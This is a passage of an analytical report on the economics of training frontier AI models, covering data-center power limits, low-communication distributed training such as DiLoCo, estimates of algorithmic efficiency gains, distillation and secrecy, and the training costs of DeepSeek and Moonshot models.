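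The missing part that delays a cluster can be a small item in its budget. Bernstein estimates that transformers take about 5% of spending, generators and turbines about 6%, and backup power supplies about 4%, but without a transformer everything else sits idle. At Epoch AI's capital costs, a finished cluster of this size would cost its owner about $29 million a month while it waited for a power connection.

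Experienced companies with a lot of money can shorten the wait. xAI built Colossus 1 from scratch in 122 days, according to Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025). A developer can also generate its own power on site, though this would probably make the facility more expensive. Epoch AI's model leaves out on-site generation. Even large developers run into power and cooling limits. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes Google, Cisco and Marvell working on networks that join data centers in different regions.

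A new developer that rents its clusters doesn't have to arrange its own power connection, but if power is scarce, providers have fewer clusters to rent out, however cheap GPUs become.

### Why training needs fast links

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch. The groups then average their corrections and apply the same update to every copy. The model is usually too big for one chip, so the chips within a group also exchange intermediate results during each training step.

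Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the example of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, sending and receiving a full set of 32-bit corrections takes about 8 days. The training run needed about 235,000 of these exchanges, which would take 5,000 years.

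Fast links don't help when some chips are slower than others, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at every step. A cluster of half H100s and half B200s would lose about 39% of its capacity if every chip got the same amount of work. Developers can give the faster chips more work, but balancing the load is awkward when the chips also differ in memory.

Colossus 1 is the best-known mixed cluster, with roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. Tom's Hardware, relying on a report by Mirae Asset Securities, says the mix held utilization to 11% and led xAI to lease the site to Anthropic. Anthropic uses it mainly for inference, which doesn't require the chips to stay synchronized.

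The mix of chips can't explain most of that low utilization. H200s have the same peak speed as H100s, so only the GB200s would be held back. If each GB200 counts as 2.3 H100s, the cluster has the capacity of 246,000 H100s. Running every chip at H100 speed would still use the capacity of 220,000. The loss of about a tenth would lower utilization from 40% to 36%.

The 11% may not refer to Colossus 1. BestHub's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* attributes the number to The Information and applies it to all of xAI's roughly 550,000 GPUs. Palazzolo's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs* gives another cause of low utilization, that GPUs sit idle between runs while researchers study the results. xAI used Colossus 1 for training before the lease, and in September 2025 Ontiveros and colleagues called it the largest fully operational cluster of its kind, leaving aside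 Google's linked data centers. Mixing chips has real drawbacks, but Colossus 1 is weak evidence that it ruins a cluster.

Hardware failures also stop synchronized training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a cluster of 32,500 chips has a failure every 16 minutes. With 150,000 chips, ordinary training did useful work only 72% of the time, or 88% if the software could continue without the failed part. Splitting the cluster into eight largely independent groups raised the time spent on useful work to 98%.

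### How training works with little communication

The best-known low-communication method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for H steps without contacting the others. The sites then work out how far each copy has moved and average the changes:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

where M is the number of sites, θ_old is the shared starting model and θ_m is site m's model after H steps. An "outer" optimizer uses Δ, along with momentum from earlier rounds, to update the shared model, and every site continues from the result. With H = 100, the sites exchange data a hundred times less often. DiLoCo's inventors went up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality.

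Sites can also send less data each time. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) kept only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096 and sent each in 14 bits (2 for the value and 12 for its position) instead of 32, which made each message 146 times smaller. Each site saved what it left out and added it to its next update, so small changes weren't lost. Because the sites exchanged data only every 30 steps, total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than if they had sent everything at every step.

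Google's newer version also removes most of the waiting. Each site keeps training while it sends pieces of its model in the background, and a central program merges whatever has arrived. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team tried this with a small model on two generations of Google chips, whose speeds differed by 18% before the team added further variation. When every site had to wait for the slowest, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Without waiting, this rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for late updates kept the chips busy and brought the score back to 37.0.

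The method can also use chips that are available only part of the time. In another experiment with a small model, a quarter more chips joined intermittently. Ordinary training then took 7% longer, because moving data to the new chips took more time than they saved, while the new method finished 10% sooner. Google DeepMind (2026) describes this as a way to use idle chips wherever they are.

Other developers split the model itself across sites, so each site holds only a few layers and needs much less memory. But the sites have to exchange intermediate results constantly and compress them heavily.

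Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining, because chips can generate attempts without communicating with each other and can use a slightly outdated copy of the model. To train its INTELLECT-2 model, Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI. A developer could therefore pretrain on one tightly connected cluster and use scattered chips for much of the remaining training.

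### The largest models and what they lost

The table lists some of the largest pretraining runs over the internet, with compute from the usual 6 × N × T formula.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | What each site held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Full model |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Some layers |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Full model |
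| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Full model |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | Some layers |

Orion-100B has the most parameters of these runs but by far the least training. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents it as a test of the system, run for about two days on 48 A100s. Covenant-72B used the most compute of these runs, but Kimi K2.5 used about 12 times as much and Grok 4 about 1,000 times as much. Covenant-72B's scores are close to those of Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. It did slightly better on the exam-style test MMLU (67.1 against 65.6) and worse on the common-sense test HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3). Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says people would have been pleased to use this kind of model in 2023 or 2024.

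Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilization" of 94.5% for Covenant-72B, which is the share of time spent training, since each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication. But each site processed about 11.8 million tokens per round on eight B200s, which is only about 22% of their peak 16-bit speed. On average, 24.4 sites submitted updates and the system used 16.9 of them, partly because it kept spares and rejected poor work, though someone still had to pay for the sites it didn't use.

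Splitting the model into layers has slowed training more so far. Orion-100B trained at about 65% of the speed of a comparable data center, or roughly 53% including pauses for synchronization. Cruz points out that one copy of the model needs only $20 an hour of A100s, while the eight B200s required at each Covenant site cost about $50 an hour. But the B200s have 3.6 times the peak speed, so they cost less per unit of computation. According to Pluralis' *AGORA* dashboard, Pluralis-8B reached 63% of the speed of a centralized setup, and Pluralis itself supplied 92% of the computing power.

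Researchers disagree about how much low-communication training reduces model quality. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the combined model's lower quality to the averaging step. Epoch AI, drawing on Google's tests, estimates that training across eight sites instead of one takes 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found no clear difference between training in eight groups and ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Better merging may explain some of that result, but benchmark scores may also be too noisy to show a moderate loss.

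If Epoch AI is right, low-communication training pays only when scattered chips are much cheaper than a cluster. Matching Kimi K2.5's compute in 90 days would take about 1,900 H100s in one cluster, or 2,850 spread over eight sites. If the cluster's contract price is $2.35 per GPU-hour, the scattered chips would have to rent for less than about $1.50, allowing for some time lost to communication. Prices could fall that far in a glut, and the developer might also avoid a long contract for one big cluster. Extending Epoch AI's estimate to separate eight-GPU servers suggests that the run would need about 900 of them and nearly four times the compute. The chips would then have to rent for about 60 cents an hour, which is below the high estimate of the price floor.

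## Algorithmic efficiency and how it reaches followers

A developer can also pay less by training with fewer operations. Better methods and data have cut the compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year, while the contract price of an H100-hour took more than two years to fall by 44%. But a new training method helps only the developers that know it, whereas any customer can benefit from a lower market price.

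### Why the biggest spenders get there first

Pilz and colleagues write the performance p that a budget of i dollars can buy as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h gives the operations the budget buys and f_a the performance they produce. An improvement in either has both an access effect (the same performance for less money) and a performance effect (more performance for the same money). The access effect can be large. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000, and in 2021 it cost $5. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of GPU price performance about every two years, which would explain a factor of four. Better methods would have to explain the remaining factor of 50.

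Suppose a leader spends $165 million on each final run, a second-tier developer spends $16.5 million and a small lab spends $1.65 million. At $2.35 per H100-hour, in BF16 and at 40% utilization, these budgets buy 10^26, 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. Budgets and prices stay the same, but methods become six times as efficient each year, and every developer adopts the improvements at the same time. A new capability, X, would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, so nobody can reach it yet. The table shows how much compute it would take to match each developer's run using today's methods.

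| | Leader | Second-tier developer | Small lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^24 |
| After one year | 6 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| After two years | 3.6 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| After three years | 2.2 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Reaches X after | 5 months | 20 months | 35 months |

By the time the small lab reaches X, the leader has moved on to models worth 100 times as much compute, the same ratio as at the start. The follower's lag in years is

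lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

where R is how many times more compute the leader used for the model the follower wants to match, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency. With a tenfold difference in compute, the lag is 25 months if efficiency triples each year and 15 months if it rises sixfold. To stay within a year of the leader, a follower with equally good methods needs at least 1/g of the compute the leader used, or a sixth in this example.

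The real lag can be longer because leaders have raised their budgets faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. The lag can also come to matter less. Pilz and colleagues point out that some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful, so followers catch up on those tasks. Some customers seem to have reached this point already. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

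### Measuring the yearly gain

The best-known recent estimate is a sixfold gain per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's capability index uses the same approach. They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

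To measure k, Ho and colleagues needed models that used the same recipe but different amounts of compute. They found enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each, and the average slope was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

A dozen Llama models therefore strongly influence the result. The first generation alone would give a fivefold gain and the second a fourfold gain. Llama 3.1 alone would give a twentyfold gain, because its slope is flatter and the formula attributes more of the progress to methods when the slope is flatter. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When they looked only at the models with the best methods for their time, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

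Most earlier estimates were lower. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covered 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research institute MIRI, gives a much higher estimate. It looks at the models that reached an existing capability with the least compute so far, and finds efficiency gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This method measures the compute needed to repeat an achievement, which may be much less than was needed to achieve it first.

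The estimated rate of efficiency gains is also sensitive to which models are compared. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, released half a year after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with 86 times less compute, which would be an annual gain of about 7,400-fold. But Grok 4 was probably an inefficient model, and its compute figure is speculative.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual inventions instead of comparing finished models. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older design, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

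The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, behaved differently because its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. At an easy target it needed 7.9 times less compute, and at a harder one 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern, by calculation, for "Chinchilla" scaling, a rule from 2022 that has developers train on more text for a given model size. (The rule it replaced came from a 2020 paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and others.)

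When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to a typical large model of 2023, they estimated a 3,360-fold efficiency gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny model of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period may have been only about twentyfold, less than cheaper hardware typically delivers in a decade. They conclude that better algorithms have mostly benefited developers with a lot of compute.

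This conclusion probably matters more to university labs than to near-frontier followers. A training run like Kimi K2.5's uses about 17 times less compute than a 10^26 FLOP run, a small difference compared with the millionfold range in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation. Both big inventions are also public. The extrapolation is shaky, since none of their experiments used more than about 10^18 FLOP.

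Even so, a leader's estimate of its progress may overstate what a follower would gain from the same methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the difference with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the company will report a 3.3-fold gain. But with only 10^25 FLOP, the new methods might produce a model that the old methods could match with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a follower limited to 10^25 FLOP would gain 2.5-fold.

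### Why the estimates differ

The estimates disagree partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | Selected inventions, extrapolated to large models |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | The most capable models, leaving out distilled ones |
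| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | The cheapest way to repeat a capability, including later training |

Data quality accounts for some of the difference. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a gain of only 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small-scale tests of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The early dataset contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the later ones use trained filters to pick out useful text from the whole internet. The better data helped more than all the changes to the model, although the post calls it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered.

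Estimates also disagree because many cover only pretraining and leave out later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scores 127, according to 机器之心. An estimate based on pretraining loss would rate the two models about equal.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho lists further problems with this research, including some in his own earlier work. One is the assumption that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for that could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. Developers may also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates measured progress. Ho's best guess for all training, including the later stages, is a tenfold efficiency gain per year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between twofold and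 fiftyfold.

Threefold and sixfold are therefore fairly cautious figures for planning, but a developer whose budget only works at sixfold is taking a large risk.

### Kaplan's claim about recent progress

Anthropic knows its own methods and compute, which outside researchers have to guess. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithms and concludes that a model's pretraining loss is now a better indicator of its abilities than its total training compute.

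The published loss figures fit this claim. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025, then fell to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2. Most Claude models that year, though perhaps not the strongest, used under 10^26 FLOP.

Ho and colleagues' data supports a milder version of Kaplan's claim. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and better methods and data alone would have added about 0.3, a little over half. That share may well have risen since their study. Kaplan's claim also concerns the compute in a training run, not the compute a company uses to find better methods, so it doesn't follow that a developer with little compute could have made the same progress.

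### Efficiency compared with a 75% price fall

The table is for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, again on H100s at $2.35 an hour, in BF16 and at 40% utilization. The last column shows the cost if the hourly price also falls by 75%, to $0.59.

| | Compute needed | Cost at $2.35 | Cost at $0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | $165 million | $41 million |
| One year, threefold gain | 3.3 × 10^25 | $55 million | $14 million |
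| One year, sixfold gain | 1.7 × 10^25 | $28 million | $7 million |
| Two years, threefold gain each year | 1.1 × 10^25 | $18 million | $5 million |
| Two years, sixfold gain each year | 2.8 × 10^24 | $5 million | $1 million |

The price fall alone saves $124 million. Efficiency gains save as much after about 15 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, or nine months if it improves sixfold. At $0.59, the price would be within the estimated range for the price floor, so it would have little room to fall further, while efficiency can keep improving.

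Near-frontier developers have to match a leader that keeps improving, so a single price fall helps them only until the leader has used it too. Steady efficiency gains give followers a lasting discount, provided they learn new methods right away, because their methods are always a year newer than those behind the model they are trying to match. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the leader keeps training with 10^26 FLOP, the cost of matching its year-old model stays at about $28 million.

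### Papers, weights and people

Published research is the cheapest way to learn a new method, but leading labs now publish less of it. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost none of that information about GPT-4 in 2023. Academic researchers and open-weight developers still publish, so a newcomer can start from methods that work, even if they aren't the best available.

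Released weights show how a model is built, and anyone can run experiments on them. They usually reveal much less about how the developer chose the training data or designed the reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the recent progress. If the license allows it, a follower can still use the model to write or grade training text.

Pilz and colleagues think that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. An engineer who has worked on a large training run also knows which ideas failed, which can save a new employer months of experiments. But hiring such engineers is expensive at the pay leading labs now offer. Competitors can also steal the methods, and theft can give them the finished model weights as well.

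Some followers work out the methods from the product itself. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, one lab moved ahead, and then others identified what was new, reproduced it and closed the gap. DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model.

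### Distillation

A developer that distills a stronger model sends it many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model on them. If the developer has the stronger model's weights, it can also train its model to match the probabilities the stronger model gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone.

The saving can be large because the stronger model has already produced the correct answers. Suppose a model solves a hard task once in ten attempts. Reinforcement learning takes 8 × N operations per generated token, where N is again the number of active parameters, so it takes 80 × N for every token of a correct answer. Training on a correct answer from another model takes 6 × N, about 13 times less. This comparison slightly overstates the saving, since a model also learns from failed attempts in reinforcement learning. DistilBERT, an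 early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI.

Distillation also gives a follower some of the benefit of better data, because copying a leading model's answers avoids part of the cost of making that data. Leading labs spend billions on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

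The largest case with a public number is a distillation campaign that Anthropic says MiniMax ran against Claude, collecting more than 13 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per reply, the replies would total 26 billion tokens. That is about 2% of what Covenant-72B trained on, far too little to pretrain a large model but plenty for later tuning. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the replies would cost $650,000, less than 0.5% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Replies five times as long would still cost only about $3 million.

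The number of exchanges doesn't show how much MiniMax's models improved, and Anthropic competes with MiniMax. As far as outsiders can tell, other followers have done well without relying heavily on distillation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that if Moonshot distilled closed American models at all, this contributed fairly little to Kimi K3, which ranked second on one broad index and third on another. It credits good work on known areas such as data, algorithms and training environments. A distilled model also needs a strong base, and copying another model's answers rarely makes it much better than that model.

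### How much secrecy slows followers down

If a follower's methods are m years behind the leader's, then matching a year-old model that took compute C requires

C × g^(m − 1)

The table gives the cost for a leader's run of 10^26 FLOP, at the same price and utilization as before.

| Follower's methods are behind by | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | $55 million | $28 million |
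| 3 months | $72 million | $43 million |
| 6 months | $95 million | $67 million |
| 12 months | $165 million | $165 million |
| 18 months | $286 million | $404 million |

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a follower that cuts its delay in adopting leaders' methods from twelve months to three lowers its training cost from $165 million to $43 million. A 75% fall in GPU prices would save it only slightly more. Secrecy is therefore worth a lot to leaders, and more so the faster methods improve.

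Anthropic acts as if information about its research could help other AI developers. When the evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

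Followers would struggle to rediscover every algorithmic advance on their own. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, a developer with equally good staff but a tenth of the research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. If the leader's efficiency rose sixfold a year, the follower's would rise only 1.9-fold without outside help, and it would soon be unable to compete. The exponents are only assumptions, but any similar formula would give a large gap.

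In practice, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. With a tenth of the compute, equally good methods, and efficiency gains of sixfold a year, the expected lag would be 15 months. The actual lag would require gains of about 52-fold a year, which is within MIRI's range for repeating an existing capability. Followers therefore seem to benefit from more than the leaders' general progress. They also need less compute because they know what to aim for and can copy some of the results.

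This comparison could make the followers look better than they are. The leaders may have used less compute than outsiders think, as Anthropic's December disclosure suggests, so the followers may have had a smaller disadvantage to overcome. Benchmarks may also miss some weaknesses. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivaled the leaders on key benchmarks, Axios reports. The release is consistent with Amodei's estimate, because those benchmarks didn't mainly test cyber skills, and open models were still at least six months behind in those skills in October.

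Public comparisons also leave out models the leaders haven't released. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on its own index, according to 机器之心. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, released two months apart, differed by 4.7 points. The leaders' lead may be a few months larger than it looks, though a near-frontier developer only has to match public models.

Secrecy has probably delayed followers by months rather than years. If their methods had been two years old, they would have needed several times the leader's compute to match a year-old model. Chinese developers have matched such models with much less than that.

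The delay before followers learn new methods could grow. McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, according to IT之家. A lab that uses an unreleased model for this research has an advantage because followers can't download or distill that model. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, using methods that are 18 months behind would raise the cost of matching the year-old model to about $520 million.

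## Budgets and results of Chinese open-weight developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba all train large models from scratch and release the weights of many of them. Some also publish the amount of training text or the GPU-hours used, so outsiders can estimate the cost of a final training run more reliably than they can for the leading American labs.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

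DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported a training cost of $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates this figure by multiplying the GPU-hours of the final run by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Many people mistook the figure for the full cost of developing the model.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
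| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The rental price used to calculate DeepSeek's $5.576 million training cost was realistic, since one-year H100 contracts cost $1.90 to $2.10 per GPU-hour that quarter. But DeepSeek trained on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so it did not pay that amount in rent.

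The GPU-hours are plausible too. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To finish in the reported GPU-hours, each chip had to average about 35% of its 16-bit peak speed. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in FP8, and utilization was only about 17–23% when measured against the higher 8-bit peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, which is within about 10% of DeepSeek's figure.

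Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million H100 hours to train and performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek's chips were no faster, and Epoch AI's compute estimate for Llama implies that both companies got almost exactly the same number of operations from each GPU-hour. Meta used 11 times as many hours because training its model took over 11 times as many operations.

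Most of that difference comes from the models' designs. V3 is a mixture of experts, so much of its network consists of many small parts, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, while Llama uses all 405 billion.

American labs can train this cheaply as well. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at the $2 per GPU-hour DeepSeek assumed. A final run costing a few million dollars is not unusual for a model with few active parameters.

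### What DeepSeek's figure leaves out

DeepSeek stated that its $5.576 million excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. Later tuning took so few hours partly because DeepSeek distilled V3's reasoning skills from one of its own R1 models, whose training cost isn't in the table. Staff costs are also missing. DeepSeek had about 150 employees, and at the older median of $330,000 per researcher they would have cost about $50 million a year, nine times the reported training cost.

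The best-known outside estimate comes from SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They estimated its total server investment at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the clusters at another $944 million. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, including roughly 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The rest were presumably mostly H20s, a less powerful chip that Nvidia could still sell in China at the time.

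These sums cover much more than the cost of V3. DeepSeek shares the GPUs with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded and financed it, and the two companies use them for trading and serving customers as well as research. In a year, the 10,000 H800s alone could supply over 30 times the GPU-hours used to train V3.

The $1.6 billion may also be too high. If DeepSeek's servers lose 28% of their value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assume, the annual loss would be about $450 million. V3's final run would equal only about 1% of that, while final runs took 10–23% of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Training other models, trading and serving customers also used some of the chips, but these uses would have to account for a great deal of the computing to explain such a large gap.

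Multiplying the cost of V3's final training run by four to ten, as for the other three companies, gives $22 million to $56 million for DeepSeek's research compute. This is at the low end of published estimates, which range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. The higher estimates may include hardware that DeepSeek kept using for later models.

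### The $294,000 for R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it made by using reinforcement learning to train V3's base model to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts the cost at $294,000, or 147,000 H800-hours at $2 each. About 101,000 of those hours went to R1-Zero, an experimental version, and 41,000 to R1 itself. Creating examples for fine-tuning took the other 5,000.

The $294,000 reported for R1 excludes the cost of V3 and of preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. The reported figures for the final training of V3 and R1 add up to $5.9 million.

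R1's two main runs needed only 512 H800s for less than 12 days, according to figures DeepSeek published later. These figures don't support Patel and colleagues' earlier suspicion that DeepSeek kept quiet about R1's compute because the number would reveal how many GPUs it had.

R1's results were very good for so little extra training. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a hard high school math competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. On a test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 30.1% and o1 scored 47.0%. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from those models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

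### V4 and the 2026 funding round

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, which puts its training compute at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Claims online put V4's training cost at $5.2 million, but the main text of DeepSeek's technical report gives neither a cost nor a number of GPU-hours. The figure is implausible for V4-Pro. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5.2 million would buy 2.6 million GPU-hours, so each chip would have to work three times as fast as in V3's pretraining. At V3's speed, pretraining V4-Pro would take 7.9 million H800-hours and cost about $16 million. Pretraining the smaller V4-Flash would cost about $4 million, so $5.2 million is possible for that model.

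These estimates leave out post-training, in which DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as math and coding, mostly with reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one. V4-Pro's pretraining compute was only 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the complete run probably crossed it.

Better methods again helped DeepSeek get stronger results from less compute. V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests, though it was trained with about 40% less compute than Epoch AI estimates for V3.2.

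DeepSeek believes V4-Pro trails the best closed models by about three to six months in reasoning. This fits the four-month gap for open-weight models on Epoch AI's overall index in May. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro rated higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in programming contests (3206 against 3168). It scored lower than GPT-5.4 at using a computer's command line (67.9% against 75.1%) and lower than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of factual knowledge (57.9% against 75.6%). V4 is no longer DeepSeek's newest version, since *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) mentions a V4.1 in September.

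In June, DeepSeek closed its first round of outside funding. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). The founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share, and the top backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026).

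The $7.4 billion is far more than another V4 would cost. At March's H100 contract price, it would pay for the compute to develop four models of 10^26 FLOP each, even if development takes ten times as much compute as the final training run. DeepSeek may therefore be planning much larger runs, though it also has to pay to run its models for customers.

### Moonshot's Kimi models

Moonshot, a startup, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and that Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That works out to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than V3. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining would have cost about $5 million.

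Kimi K2.5 followed in January 2026, built on K2's base model. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, including the base model's training. The additional training therefore took about as much compute as training K2.

Moonshot had reportedly raised $500 million the month before and was seeking more at a valuation of $4.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026). The $500 million was about 50 times the likely cost of K2.5's final training, including K2's share.

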